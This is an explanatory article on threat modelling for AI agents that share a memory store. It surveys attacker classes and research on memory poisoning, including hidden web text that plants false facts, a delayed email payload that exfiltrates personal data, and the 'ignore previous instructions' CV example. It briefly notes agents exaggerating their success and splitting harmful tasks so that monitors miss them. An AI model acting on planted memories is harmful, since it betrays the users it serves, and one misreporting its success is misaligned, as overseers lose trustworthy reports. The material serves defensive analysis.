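# Threat modelling for AI agents that share knowledge: attackers from revoked members to compromised infrastructure

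## How AI agents share knowledge and what needs protecting

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next action, such as opening a file, fetching a web page or running a command. By default an agent loses what it learned when a session ends, so developers attach persistent memory, and increasingly they connect several agents to the same memory. A shared store is a database, memory or forum where several agents publish and retrieve entries. An entry could be a fact, a fix for a bug, a policy or a record of past work. One company may keep the store for its own staff, or strangers may write to it, as on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A member is a person, organisation or agent with valid credentials to read or write to the store.

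Sharing saves work, but it also means that an agent acts on text its owner never saw, from a writer its owner may never have met. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, argues that a fact one agent writes may later be used on behalf of another, so limits on who may see and do what have to hold between parties as well as within one.

### One entry, from discovery to use

Mozilla.ai, Mozilla's AI company, released the open-source system cq in March 2026 and pitched it as a version of Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, for coding agents. It is a convenient example because its documentation describes nearly every step. The software is still at version 0.x, and parts of the design have not been built yet.

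In an example from Mozilla.ai, an agent connecting a web shop to Stripe, a payments company, sends requests too fast. Stripe refuses some of them, but the refusals arrive with HTTP status 200, which normally means success, and the error is in the body of the response. After a few failed attempts the agent works this out and calls a tool named "propose". The draft entry has subject tags and three pieces of text: what happened, why it matters and what to do. *Schema*, cq's reference for data formats, allows up to 2,000 characters for the text on what to do. This field matters most for security because its purpose is to direct another agent's behaviour.

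*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways an agent comes to save information. Someone may explicitly tell the agent to remember something. It may have a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful. The system may save a summary of a long session when the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) fills up. Or the agent may turn a task it has just finished into a reusable procedure. A cq user can ask for an entry directly, as in the example in Mozilla.ai's *Quickstart*, but cq mostly relies on a standing instruction, so the model chooses what to share with everyone else.

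The next stage is admission. Mozilla.ai's *Architecture* describes automatic checks for personal data, prompt injection and poor quality, after which the entry goes into a local store, a small database on the developer's own machine. The entry stays there unless the developer has connected a remote store. In that case, according to the current *Introduction*, cq sends local entries to the remote store when the plugin starts, and other agents can retrieve them after a human reviewer approves them.

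A team can run the remote store on its own server or use Mozilla.ai's hosted service, announced in *cq exchange*. The hosted service gives each user a private namespace, a section of the store that only that user's agents can reach. It also has a public commons that any agent may query. So far, only Mozilla.ai adds to the commons. Outside contributions and shared namespaces for organisations are still on its roadmap.

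Weeks later, a second agent gets a Stripe task and queries the store before writing code. cq ranks entries mainly by how much their tags overlap with the query's. It measures this overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared tags divided by the number of distinct tags across both sets. A query tagged "api, payments, stripe" and an entry tagged "api, payments, error-handling" share two of four distinct tags, which gives 0.5. Tag overlap has a weight of 0.55, and matches on programming language, framework and pattern have a weight of 0.15 each. If the language matches but the framework and pattern don't, the entry scores 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.425.

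Many other memory systems compare meanings instead of tags. A separate model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the system returns the entries whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the question's. Either way, the score measures only whether an entry is about the right subject, so a false entry about Stripe rate limits can score as high as a true one. For this reason, the design in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) uses similarity only to collect candidates. It then removes entries the asking agent has no right to see, resolves conflicts between older and newer versions, and attaches a record of origin before ranking what remains.

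Finally, the text of the entry enters the second agent's prompt, in the same stream as the user's request and the developer's standing instructions. The agent reads that it should check the response body for an error before treating a request as successful, and writes its code accordingly. It can then confirm the entry if the advice works or flag it if it doesn't.

### Confidence and review

In its launch post, *cq*, Mozilla.ai wrote that "knowledge earns trust through use, not authority." In practice, trust is a confidence score that starts at 0.5 for a new entry. Each confirmation adds 0.1 and each flag subtracts 0.15, with the score kept between 0 and 1. Five confirmations therefore take a new entry to the maximum, and four flags take it to zero.

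*Proposal* (Wilson, 2026), the design document for cq, describes a more demanding scheme, in which confidence would begin to fall after 90 days without a fresh confirmation, and three confirmations from three independent organisations could outweigh 800 from agents in only two. The published schema has no setting for either rule. Every confirmation adds the same 0.1, so trust through use is only as reliable as the store's ability to recognise when five accounts belong to one user.

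People provide the other check. Besides proposing entries as it works, an agent can review a whole session on command and draft candidate entries, which the developer can approve with a click. Mozilla.ai thinks this may be too easy. Its post *First Line of Defense for cq* warns that automation bias, the habit of trusting an automated decision over one's own judgement, could lead to leaked API keys and personal data. To counter this, Mozilla.ai adopted VIBE✓, a checklist by Lauren Mushro, who works on responsible AI at the Bank of Montreal. Before the developer sees a candidate, an automatic pass checks it for things it might expose, gaps between what the fix intends and what it does, blind spots and unusual cases. It marks the candidate as clean, a soft concern or a hard finding. It adds a one-line reason to a soft concern and a cleaned-up rewrite to a hard finding, but the developer still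 decides whether to approve the entry.

This is slightly at odds with the framework's own advice that people, not agents, should do the part about exposure. Mozilla.ai also concedes that checklists cannot remove automation bias and a developer facing a deadline may approve entries without reviewing them properly.

Wilson acknowledges that reviewers can judge whether an entry looks correct, general and safe, but cannot recreate the conditions in which the agent made its observation. Review should catch an entry that contains a password, but even careful review is much less likely to catch a plausible lie about how an obscure interface behaves, because checking it would mean repeating the work that the store exists to save.

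### Why a stored entry can take over an agent

A false entry misleads an agent as a bad manual misleads a person. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in text it was given as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may obey it.

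Older software had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can fix it completely because a database engine handles commands and values differently, and they can force user input to remain a value. A language model has no such division. It receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to favour instructions from trusted places, or put markers around outside text. Both help, but the distinction is still not inherent to the model, and David C thinks prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely has.

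*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) shows part of how prompt injection works. Chat systems label each stretch of text with its source, such as the user or a tool. By measuring the models' internal activity, the researchers found that style often overrides the label, so text that sounds like the user's registers as the user's, even inside a web page. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Entries in a shared store are prone to this confusion because useful entries tend to sound like instructions anyway.

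Ordinary prompt injection works only if the hostile text is in the model's input each time. But Dash and colleagues point out that an attacker who gets text into memory needs to succeed only once, and later sessions retrieve the text as trusted knowledge. They tested these attacks on two agent systems and report an average success rate of 50.46%, counting an attack as successful if the store ends up holding the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it.

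In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) put hostile text into documents, let an assistant process them, then removed the documents and opened new conversations. The attack worked only if the assistant saved the planted memory, retrieved it later and acted on it. Models differed greatly at the saving stage. GPT-5.5 saved planted memories in up to 99.8% of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 15 of the 200 trials that aimed at later agent actions. In one set-up, where a separate program managed the memory, all three steps succeeded in 41.0–73.9% of tests of conversational behaviour, depending on the model.

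Each of these memories served a single user. In a shared store, the attacker still has to get the entry saved only once, but every member who later asks a related question gives it another chance to be retrieved and obeyed. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview of the field, therefore advises that a note should not gain the authority of an approved instruction merely because it has persisted.

### Five properties to protect

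Confidentiality means that only those with a right to an entry can read it. Mozilla.ai's post on VIBE✓ gives an example of an accidental leak, in which an agent fixes a database timeout and proposes an entry that includes the address of an internal test server and details of how a login endpoint handles retries. Once the entry is in a shared store, every reader can see these details of the company's systems.

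An entry has integrity if nobody has planted or changed it without authorization. Pulipaka and colleagues describe a planted memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The address belongs to the attacker, who then receives each later export.

Freshness is separate from authenticity, because an authentic entry can be out of date. If one agent updates a customer's shipping address but another keeps retrieving the old one, the parcel goes to the wrong house. A memory service can also reject corrections. When Margalit and colleagues tested their own service, MemClaw, they found that a filter against near-duplicates sometimes rejected new facts that contradicted old ones before they reached the component that handles contradictions. This can happen because a correction usually closely resembles the entry it corrects. Human review also delays urgent corrections,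 which wait in the same queue as everything else.

Availability means that members can reach the store and get useful answers when they need them. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists denial of service, in which an attacker overwhelms a system until it stops responding, among the risks of agents working together. If such an attack makes cq unavailable, the agent with the Stripe task goes back to trial and error, which takes about four minutes and 12,000 tokens in Wilson's illustration. That delay is a nuisance, but an outage is more serious for an agent that has to look up a safety policy before acting.

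Attribution is the ability to establish who or what an entry came from. It depends on provenance, the record of an entry's origin, including any earlier entries it was derived from. cq's schema makes the creator field optional. If that field is blank, an operator who discovers a malicious entry cannot use it to find and remove the same writer's other entries. Good records are feasible, at least on a small scale. In the MemClaw tests, Margalit and colleagues rebuilt all 50 of their four-step chains of derived entries with the correct writers.

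### Some terms from computer security

A threat model is a statement of what needs protecting, who might attack it, what those attackers can do and which parts of the system the defender assumes are sound. Its exclusions limit what a study can show. Dash and colleagues, for instance, assume an outsider who can put text on web pages and in emails but cannot touch the memory directly, and they explicitly exclude memories shared by several users. Their results therefore don't show what a dishonest user could do to a shared memory.

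A credential is what a member presents to show that it is allowed access, such as a password, a certificate or an API key (a long secret string that a program sends with its requests). The server can check the credential but not who is using it, so a stolen key still works. cq exchange issues keys that expire, which limits how long a stolen one can be used.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects entries on a stolen disk or in transit across a network, but it doesn't stop a member from keeping a copy of an entry they legitimately decrypted.

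A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from a piece of data. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good procedure nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint. A member who noted an entry's hash last month can therefore tell whether the entry has changed since.

A signer computes a digital signature for a text with a private key, and anybody can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the keyholder signed exactly this text. The text may still be false, and an attacker who controls the signer's agent can produce valid signatures.

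### The attackers

Outsiders have no credentials and plant text in web pages, emails or code that members' agents will read. Hijacked agents belong to honest members and still have valid credentials, but they follow an attacker's instructions. Dishonest members use their legitimate access to write false entries or steal what they can read. Revoked members have lost their permission but may still have a working key or private copies, and their old entries may still influence other agents. A compromised store operator, either corrupt or hacked, controls the servers that hold and return everyone's entries. Compromised suppliers provide the identity services, software or models that the store and its members depend on, and can undermine them without logging in.

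## How to list the possible attackers

These six groups come from asking the same questions about everyone who touches a shared store. A team can do the same for its own system in seven steps.

1. Draw the data flows. Put down a box for each person, program and server, and an arrow wherever information passes between them. In cq, text travels from an error message or web page to an agent, then to the local store, the remote store, a reviewer and another member's agent. Include the arrows that people tend to forget, such as those from the identity service that issues keys, the site that delivers plugin updates and the model provider that receives every prompt.

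2. Mark the trust boundaries, which are the points where data or control passes between parties that the team trusts to different degrees. It is easy to miss the one between the store and the agent that retrieves from it. Both may belong to the same company, but the text of the entry could have come from anyone. An agent may need several boundaries because, according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*, a security firm's guide, it acts like a user, a service and a data pipeline at the same time.

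3. For every party, write down what it can read, write, alter, withhold and impersonate. Writing means adding something new under one's own name, and altering means changing what is already there. A party withholds when it keeps an entry, a correction or a notice of revocation from people who should get it. Answer from what the party's keys and position allow. A hosting company may forbid its staff to read entries, but if the disks hold plain text, the staff can read them.

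4. Ask what each party keeps after it leaves. Besides working keys, private copies and old entries, look for accounts that it invited and entries that other agents derived from its own.

5. Merge parties with equal abilities into one class, whatever their motives. A bored student and an intelligence service belong together if all either can do is edit a public web page. A thief with a stolen key belongs with the dishonest members until the owner notices, because the server can't tell them apart. Motive still helps a team guess how likely an attack is.

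6. State which classes may collude. One person can also hold two positions, for example an engineer at the hosting company who has a member account.

7. Write down who and what the analysis assumes to be honest. This might include the identity service, the encryption library and the reviewers' laptops. Everything on this list is a possible attacker that nobody has examined.

For a store that checks a key on every request but neither encrypts nor signs its entries, the steps give roughly this table:

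| Class | Can read | Can write or alter | Can withhold | Can impersonate | Keeps after access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Public entries | Web pages, emails and code that agents read | Its own pages; may also flood the store with traffic | The user, by imitating the user's style | Planted text and any entries made from it |
| Hijacked agent | Whatever its owner may read | Entries and confirmations in its owner's name | Warnings its owner would have sent | Its owner | Planted memories; the attacker keeps any data it sent out |
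| Dishonest member | Whatever its permissions allow | Its own entries, confirmations and flags | What it knows | Independent members, through extra accounts | See the next row |
| Revoked member | Old copies; new entries until every server enforces the revocation | The same as before, until every server enforces the revocation | What it knows | A current member, with a borrowed or forgotten key | Copies, surviving keys, old entries, invited accounts |
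| Compromised store operator | All entries and queries | Anything in the store | Any entry, correction or revocation | Any member | Backups and logs |
| Compromised supplier | Whatever passes through its product, such as prompts | Code, model behaviour or login records | Updates or logins | Any member, if it runs the identity service | Installed code and credentials it issued |

Hijacked agents and dishonest members look the same to the server. They are separate classes because the attacker behind a hijacked agent steers it through planted text, holds no key, and learns only what the agent sends back. A hijacked agent also has an honest owner, who may notice and stop it.

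A team can use the table to check what a defence would achieve. For example, if members sign their entries and readers check the signatures against keys they didn't get from the operator, the operator can no longer invent an entry in a member's name, but it can still leave out a real one.

### Two attackers in a student project

One of the clearest published threat models for a shared store comes from a student assignment in CS 161, the computer security course at the University of California, Berkeley. Students write a program for storing and sharing files on a server they cannot trust. CS 161's *Design Overview* for spring 2026 describes two databases. Keystore holds public keys, which nobody can change or delete once they are added. Datastore holds everything else, and an attacker controls it.

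The Datastore Adversary can read, change and list everything in Datastore. It can take snapshots and compare them, and it sees which user calls which function and when. It knows the program's source code but has no user account.

CS 161's *Sharing and Revocation* introduces the Revoked User Adversary, who once had access to a file and may have recorded every value their computer handled, including keys. They can read and write in Datastore directly, but they can't list its contents, so they can reach an item only if they know its 16-byte identifier. Their only goal is to regain access to the file. The students' program must stop them from reading later versions, changing the file unnoticed or detecting when somebody updates it. It must also cut off everyone who got the file through them. If Alice shares a file with Bob and Bob shares it with Dana, revoking Bob's access must also revoke Dana's.

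The staff then specify that neither attacker performs a rollback, which means restoring an old value in place of a newer one, and that the two never work together. These limits spare the students some difficult work.

The project has excluded rollback attacks, in which an attacker replaces a file with an older version, in editions from 2020 to 2026. CS 161's *Threat Model* for spring 2021 explains that the program could not detect one. The program is stateless: it remembers nothing between sessions and recovers everything from a username and password. An old version of a file passes every check because the owner did write it. To detect the swap, the program would need a record of the latest version that the attacker can't reset, such as a counter on the user's laptop or a hash that users compare with each other. Keystore can't hold that record because its contents never change.

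Without this assumption, revocation could fail. Suppose Alice revokes Bob, and her program moves the file and encrypts it under a new key. The server then restores the whole database to its state from the day before. Alice logs in, her program finds the old key and the old location, and everything seems to work. Her program then encrypts her next edit with the old key and saves it at the old location, both of which Bob knows.

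CS 161's assignment *An End-to-End Encrypted File Sharing System* (fall 2020) lets the program ignore a malicious server's rollback of a whole file. The program must still bind the parts of a file together so that the server cannot pass off a mixture of old and new data as the current file.

If Bob and the server act separately, a program could in principle revoke Bob's access without changing the key. It would move the file to a new random address and tell only the remaining users where it went. Bob would still have the old key but couldn't find the file, and the server could see the file but wouldn't have the key. If the two cooperate, the server can give Bob the encrypted file and he can decrypt it. A new key would prevent that, but the server could still tell Bob about every update, because it sees each call. Hiding the timing from both would take a much more resource-intensive defence,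 such as constant dummy traffic.

In CS 161's 2020 assignment, one adversary controlled the server, the network and one or more malicious users. By fall 2021, the course's *Threat Model* described two independent adversaries.

Four other assumptions also save work:

| Assumption | Defence it makes unnecessary | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Keystore is honest | Checking public keys by another route | Someone swaps in their own key and reads what Alice encrypts for Bob |
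| Users turn malicious only after revocation (spring 2021) | Checking what current users write | A user with valid access stores false information |
| Attacks happen only between function calls (spring 2026) | Checking permission again at the moment of use | Access ends after the check but before the write |
| The program only has to detect tampering (spring 2026) | Backups and extra copies | The server deletes everything, and the program correctly reports an error |

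Trusting users until their access ends is reasonable for an exercise in cryptography, but it would be a bad assumption for agents that share knowledge. A current member can write a convincing lie, and an honest member's agent can repeat one after reading a deceptive web page.

Rollbacks can also be legitimate. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), a paper on protecting stored state, criticises earlier defences for treating every rollback as an attack, although administrators often have to return to an old release when a new one crashes. A threat model for a shared store should therefore specify who may restore a backup and how members will find out.

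### What the standard lists contain

Most teams start from a published list of threats. The oldest in common use is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The team takes each part of the system and asks which of the six could happen there. Most of the properties a shared store needs correspond to one of these threats, but freshness has no category of its own.

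Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that STRIDE is a good start but leaves out data poisoning, attacks on machine learning and the ways agents affect each other. His alternative, MAESTRO, divides an agent system into seven layers:

1. foundation models
2. data operations, including databases and retrieval
3. agent frameworks, the toolkits for building agents
4. deployment and infrastructure
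5. evaluation and observability
6. security and compliance, which cuts across the others
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and other agents

Each layer has its own threats. Those to infrastructure include compromised container images (packaged copies of software), and those to the ecosystem include impersonation, fake ratings and tampering with the registry where agents find each other. A shared store belongs mainly in layer 2, but what Huang calls data poisoning in that layer concerns training data, so a false entry that agents read while they work fits it only loosely.

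OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has published a closer match, the *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), which applies its existing catalogue of agent threats to systems of several agents. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, part of an online playbook based on the guide, reproduces the 15 core threats. The first is memory poisoning, with shared memory among its warning signs. Others include tool misuse, spoofed identities, untraceable actions, false outputs that spread from agent to agent, and overloaded human reviewers. The playbook adds further threats for each layer and 12 "blindspot" vectors that it describes as poorly covered elsewhere.

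In December 2025, OWASP (2025) also released a Top 10 for agentic applications, based partly on real incidents. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, summarise its entries: goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents.

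These categories overlap. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to a protocol that connects agents to tools, gives the example of a "rug pull", in which a tool changes its behaviour after the user has approved it. A rug pull falls under several OWASP headings but has no heading of its own.

A bigger problem for listing attackers is that the lists mostly describe what goes wrong, not who does it. An outsider, a hijacked agent, a dishonest member or the store's operator can each cause memory poisoning. A team that filters incoming web pages and marks memory poisoning as handled may have stopped the outsider, but it hasn't dealt with the other three. For example, the filter does nothing about an operator who edits the database directly.

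### How a list by component misses a former member

Suppose a contractor's agent has used a company's shared knowledge store for a year, and the company revokes the contractor's access on Monday. On Tuesday a security reviewer examines each component and passes them all. The login service checks keys, the database encrypts its disks, retrieval filters entries by permission, and the agents run in sandboxes (closed-off environments that limit what a program can touch).

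The reviewer may never ask whether a second server still accepts the contractor's key, what the contractor copied last month, or how many of today's entries came from the contractor's agent. These problems become visible only when someone follows one party over time, because none of them is a fault in a component on Tuesday. This is the reason for step 4.

Christian Schneider's *Threat modeling agentic AI* describes a similar problem with multi-stage attacks. His example is a STRIDE review of a company's AI assistant, in which the email component passes because access to the mailbox is authenticated and limited. An attacker can still send an email that plants something in the assistant's memory and changes what it does in a later session, even though each tool call involved is legitimate.

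The lists cover part of the revoked-member problem. The MAESTRO playbook includes among its blindspot vectors a change of permissions between when an agent checks them and when it acts, and notes that this gap can be long when agents work asynchronously. MAESTRO's *Overview* also warns of identity sprawl, the build-up of service accounts, API keys and tokens in a system with dozens of agents. This sprawl makes it easy to miss a key when someone leaves. But neither warning would lead a team to look for the contractor's private copies or old entries.

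MAESTRO's full process goes beyond listing components, with separate phases for analysing threat actors, trust boundaries and the movement of valuable data before the team identifies threats. A team that does these phases carefully could well find the contractor. MAESTRO's 30-minute *Quickstart* is riskier because it has no step for listing attackers. It covers business context, layers, trust boundaries, top threats and quick mitigations.

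Even the full process can sort attackers in an unhelpful way. MAESTRO's worked example *Generic RAG Agent* lists actors including a malicious customer, a disgruntled employee and a competitor, each with a motive and a rough level of capability. "Disgruntled employee" could mean a current or a former employee. The two may share a motive, but they hold different keys and require different defences against them.

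### How complete the lists are

Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure how well 16 security frameworks cover multi-agent systems. They wrote the study for Crew Scaler, a US organisation applying for charitable status, in response to a request for information from NIST, the US standards agency.

They began with an 86-chapter technical description of such systems. A generative AI model then searched it for threats, with an explanation required of why each one differed from the known risks of a single agent, and produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them for accuracy and relevance, and the final scoring used 193 items in nine categories. For each item, a framework scored 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct, specific mitigation. A framework's coverage is the share of items on which it scored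 at least 2.

OWASP's agentic work came first with 65.3%. The US Defense Department's toolkit for generative AI and ATFAA-SHIELD, a framework by two authors at Amazon Web Services, each reached 62.2%. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, got 52.8% and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 48.7%. The Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines, which are mostly about ethical oversight, scored lowest with 6.2%. Specific help was rare in all of them, and even OWASP scored a 3 on only 28 of the 193 items.

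The results are mildly encouraging for shared stores. Memory poisoning had the highest average of the nine categories, though at 1.578 it was still only about halfway between minimal and moderate. Non-determinism, a model's tendency to behave differently on the same input, had the lowest average at 1.231, and data leakage had the second lowest at 1.340.

The abstract's claim that no framework covers a majority of any single category also cannot be right. OWASP averages 2.16 on identity and provenance, so it must have scored at least 2 on more than half of those items. If it had covered only half, its average could not exceed 2, even with a 3 on every item it covered. The abstract was probably meant to make the weaker claim in the body of the study, that no category reaches the average at which most frameworks would offer meaningful guidance.

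The percentages also depend heavily on how the items are divided. Non-determinism has 34 items and injection has 7, so a framework that covered only injection, however well, would score less than 4%. The scores measure whether a document addresses a threat, not whether its advice works. They are useful for choosing what to read first, but OWASP's 65.3% doesn't mean that its advice would stop two-thirds of attacks.

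In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) looked for gaps in the guide by hand. They propose 17 more classes of threat, and judge that the guide misses ten of them and partly covers seven.

Several threats matter for a shared store. An attacker can split a harmful task among agents that each behave acceptably, so monitoring any one of them reveals nothing. An agent that checks other agents' work on a message board can confuse who wrote what. Even without an attacker, a legitimate agent may exaggerate its success to protect its score, and other agents may then build on a fix that never worked. Attackers may also target the people who maintain open-source software with AI-generated disinformation or blackmail.

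Many of the 17 classes have no attacker. For example, goals can drift as one agent passes a task to another, and a hallucinated fact can spread because the next agent trusts it. These problems deserve attention, but adding them to a list of attackers would make the list less clear, since taking away someone's key won't prevent them. None of the 17 classes covers a participant whose permission has ended.

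### Which attackers researchers actually test

Experiments need a narrower threat model than a real system does, because each extra ability the attacker has makes it harder to tell what caused the damage. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually explicit threat model. The attacker is a legitimate participant that runs one agent or service with valid credentials and controls only what its role normally lets it publish or return. It knows public information and whatever the other agents properly send it.

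They exclude stolen or forged credentials, broken encryption, compromised servers, direct changes to another agent's prompts or tools, collusion, side channels (such as leaks through timing), supply-chain attacks and denial of service by volume. They test one dishonest member and trust nearly everything else in the table above.

That member can still do a lot. In one finance task, a coordinating agent needs to know whether a batch of payments has approval. The attacker rewrites the public description of its own service so that the coordinator might choose it as the source. The attack succeeds locally if the coordinator does so, but it causes harm only if the agent handling the payments believes the answer and releases the batch instead of checking the records.

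Liu and colleagues built 975 pairs of tasks like this, each with a harmless and a malicious version that differ in one property the attacker controls. They ran the pairs on three protocols for communication between agents and with three models (MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra). Their attack success rate is the share of completed pairs in which the local step worked. A second rate is the share of those successes that led to verified harm. If the local step works in 90 of 100 completed pairs and 45 of those 90 lead to verified harm, the rates are 90% and 50%.

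The local step often worked at least 90% of the time. The rate of harm ranged from 7.1% to 100%, depending on the model, the protocol and the type of attack. In the type closest to a poisoned entry, an agent treats text from elsewhere as a trusted fact or as authorisation. When the local step of this attack worked on A2A, one of the three protocols, it led to harm 88.9–91.7% of the time.

Stolen keys or a second account could only help this attacker, so the results are conservative in that respect. But the researchers designed every task so that the manipulated information would matter to the outcome. Much of what agents exchange in ordinary work matters less, so the figures don't predict how often such an attack would cause harm in practice.

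The exclusions also limit what the results show about the study's defence, a guard that checks whether a message has the authority for its proposed use. On the finance tasks with MiniMax-M3, the guard lowered the average attack success rate from 86.1% to 53.8% and the rate of harm from 65.5% to 31.2%, but it also reduced the number of tasks completed. The guard relies on evidence about identities and routes from infrastructure that the study assumes to be honest, so a compromised operator could give it false evidence.

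Better records also make it easier to find the culprit. When a model had only the protocols' own logs, its F1 score, which combines the share of culprits it finds with the share of its accusations that are correct, averaged 29.7%. With records that linked each message to its later effects, the score rose to 95.5%. This is a strong reason to keep such records, provided the attacker can't edit them.

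Other threat models set different limits on what an attacker can do. CryptPad's *Threat Model*, for an encrypted office suite, assumes that the server may expose data but won't maliciously alter or delete it, while an attacker on the network can change, delete and replay messages. It considers the assumption about the server realistic because an outside organisation running CryptPad once had to give law enforcement access to its encrypted data. CS 161 assumes a more hostile server, which can change anything but never goes back to an old version.

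None of these threat models covers a former member who works with a server that can roll back. The 2020 edition of CS 161 includes cooperation but excludes rollback. A company can't fill this gap by combining the results for each attacker, because a defence that stops each one separately may fail when they cooperate, as it does when Bob has the key and the server has the file.

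## Outsiders who plant text that agents read

An outsider can put text where a member's agent will find it and hope that the agent saves it to the store. They have no account or key, and they can't send requests to the store themselves.

### From a web page to another task

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes how the security company Forcepoint demonstrated this attack with a travel assistant. The assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Near the bottom, a short paragraph hidden from human visitors names a certain company as the official provider for emergency bookings. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends that company.

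The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker publishes a page designed to rank well for a search the agent is likely to make.
2. The agent's browser tool downloads the whole page. Language models handle raw HTML badly, so a separate program extracts the text first. It doesn't distinguish visible from hidden text, and the model receives both as one plain document.
3. The agent saves the claim as a useful fact about how the organisation handles travel.
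4. A later question about travel retrieves the fact, and the agent acts on it.

Outsiders can also plant text in places other than web pages. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* lists some that Forcepoint warns about, including shared documents, support tickets, email footers, chat messages and PDFs.

In a shared store, step 4 can affect a different member. The member whose agent read the page may never book a flight, but a colleague's agent can retrieve the entry without having seen the page or its hidden paragraph. A false fact about whom to call is enough for the attack to work, even if the entry contains no command.

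### Why authentication and signatures do not help

The agent that proposes the entry belongs to an honest member, so it can sign the entry with a valid key.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes how an attacker can make the origin even harder to see by planting only the ingredients of an attack in outside sources. The agent retrieves them, summarises them as usual and saves the summary as a new entry under its own name. The harmful text never existed outside the store, so comparing entries with known malicious pages won't find it. Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, calls mixing untrusted data with trusted data "trust laundering" in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026).

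In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) write that to tell a legitimate action from an attack, a system has to identify which text in the prompt led the model to act and where that text came from. The same command to delete a file, for example, may be a clean-up that the user asked for or sabotage prompted by text on a web page. Access control doesn't identify the text or its source. Identifying the text is especially difficult because it has to be inferred from the workings of a neural network, and Siu and colleagues accept that a perfect method may not exist.

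### A payload that waits for the right conversation

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tests a delayed attack on a simulated email assistant that can read and send messages. The attacker sends the assistant one email. When the assistant reads the inbox, it saves the planted text to its memory. Nothing unusual happens until many sessions later, when the user asks for help with tax, health, money, a legal matter or an identity document. The memory then leads the assistant to email the user's message to the attacker. An attack counts as successful only if the attacker receives all the personal details in the message.

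The researchers used an automated search to write the emails. In each round, a model proposed eight variants, the system tried them on the assistant, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. The search stopped at a perfect score or after 40 rounds. The researchers then tested the best email on four new cases with different wording and personal details. They assumed that the attacker knows the assistant's standing instructions, tools and type of memory, but can't see inside the model. This is a generous assumption, but an attacker could build a copy of a public product and practise on it.

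The assistant used one of four kinds of memory. The first is an explicit list of facts that the agent keeps. The second is Mem0, an open-source system in which a separate model extracts facts from conversations. The third cuts old conversations into chunks and retrieves the most relevant ones, and the fourth simply keeps as much recent history as fits in the context window. These were the success rates after 100 harmless sessions, with no defence:

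| Memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, using emails written for GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Retrieved chunks | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Recent history | 100% | 60% | 35% |

The paper's headline figure of 85–100% covers only the most vulnerable memory for each of the first two models. GPT-5-mini with an explicit list was much safer. The GPT-5 results are probably too low, because nobody optimised the emails against that model.

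The figures are also less precise than they look. Each is supposed to average 60 runs, but every one is a multiple of 5%, which is what 20 runs would produce. The success rate also depended heavily on the order of the harmless sessions. When Das and colleagues reshuffled them 20 times, its standard deviation was 43 percentage points for retrieved chunks and 33 for recent history. Still, the attack showed no sign of fading over 100 sessions.

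### What the attacker knows about the victim

An outsider has to guess what the victim will ask about later. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, July 2026) therefore separates attackers by what they know. Internal attackers, such as employees, contractors and vendors, know colleagues' names, current projects and how the organisation works. External attackers have only public information, such as company websites and professional networking pages. Both send an email or calendar invitation with a disguised payload. Neither has direct access to the memory or the user's account, so even a well-informed vendor without credentials for the store counts as an outsider here.

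In one example, an attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague has a new address. The agent saves the change, and the user's next message to that colleague goes to the attacker.

An external attacker can partly make up for the lack of inside knowledge. In an attack described by Torres and colleagues, the attacker groups a public collection of office emails by topic and picks the topic closest to the request they want to target. They then rewrite the payload until its embedding is close, on average, to those of the emails in that topic. In the experiments, agents using two of the four language models retrieved the planted memory about 94% of the time, even though the attacker used a different embedding model from the agents.

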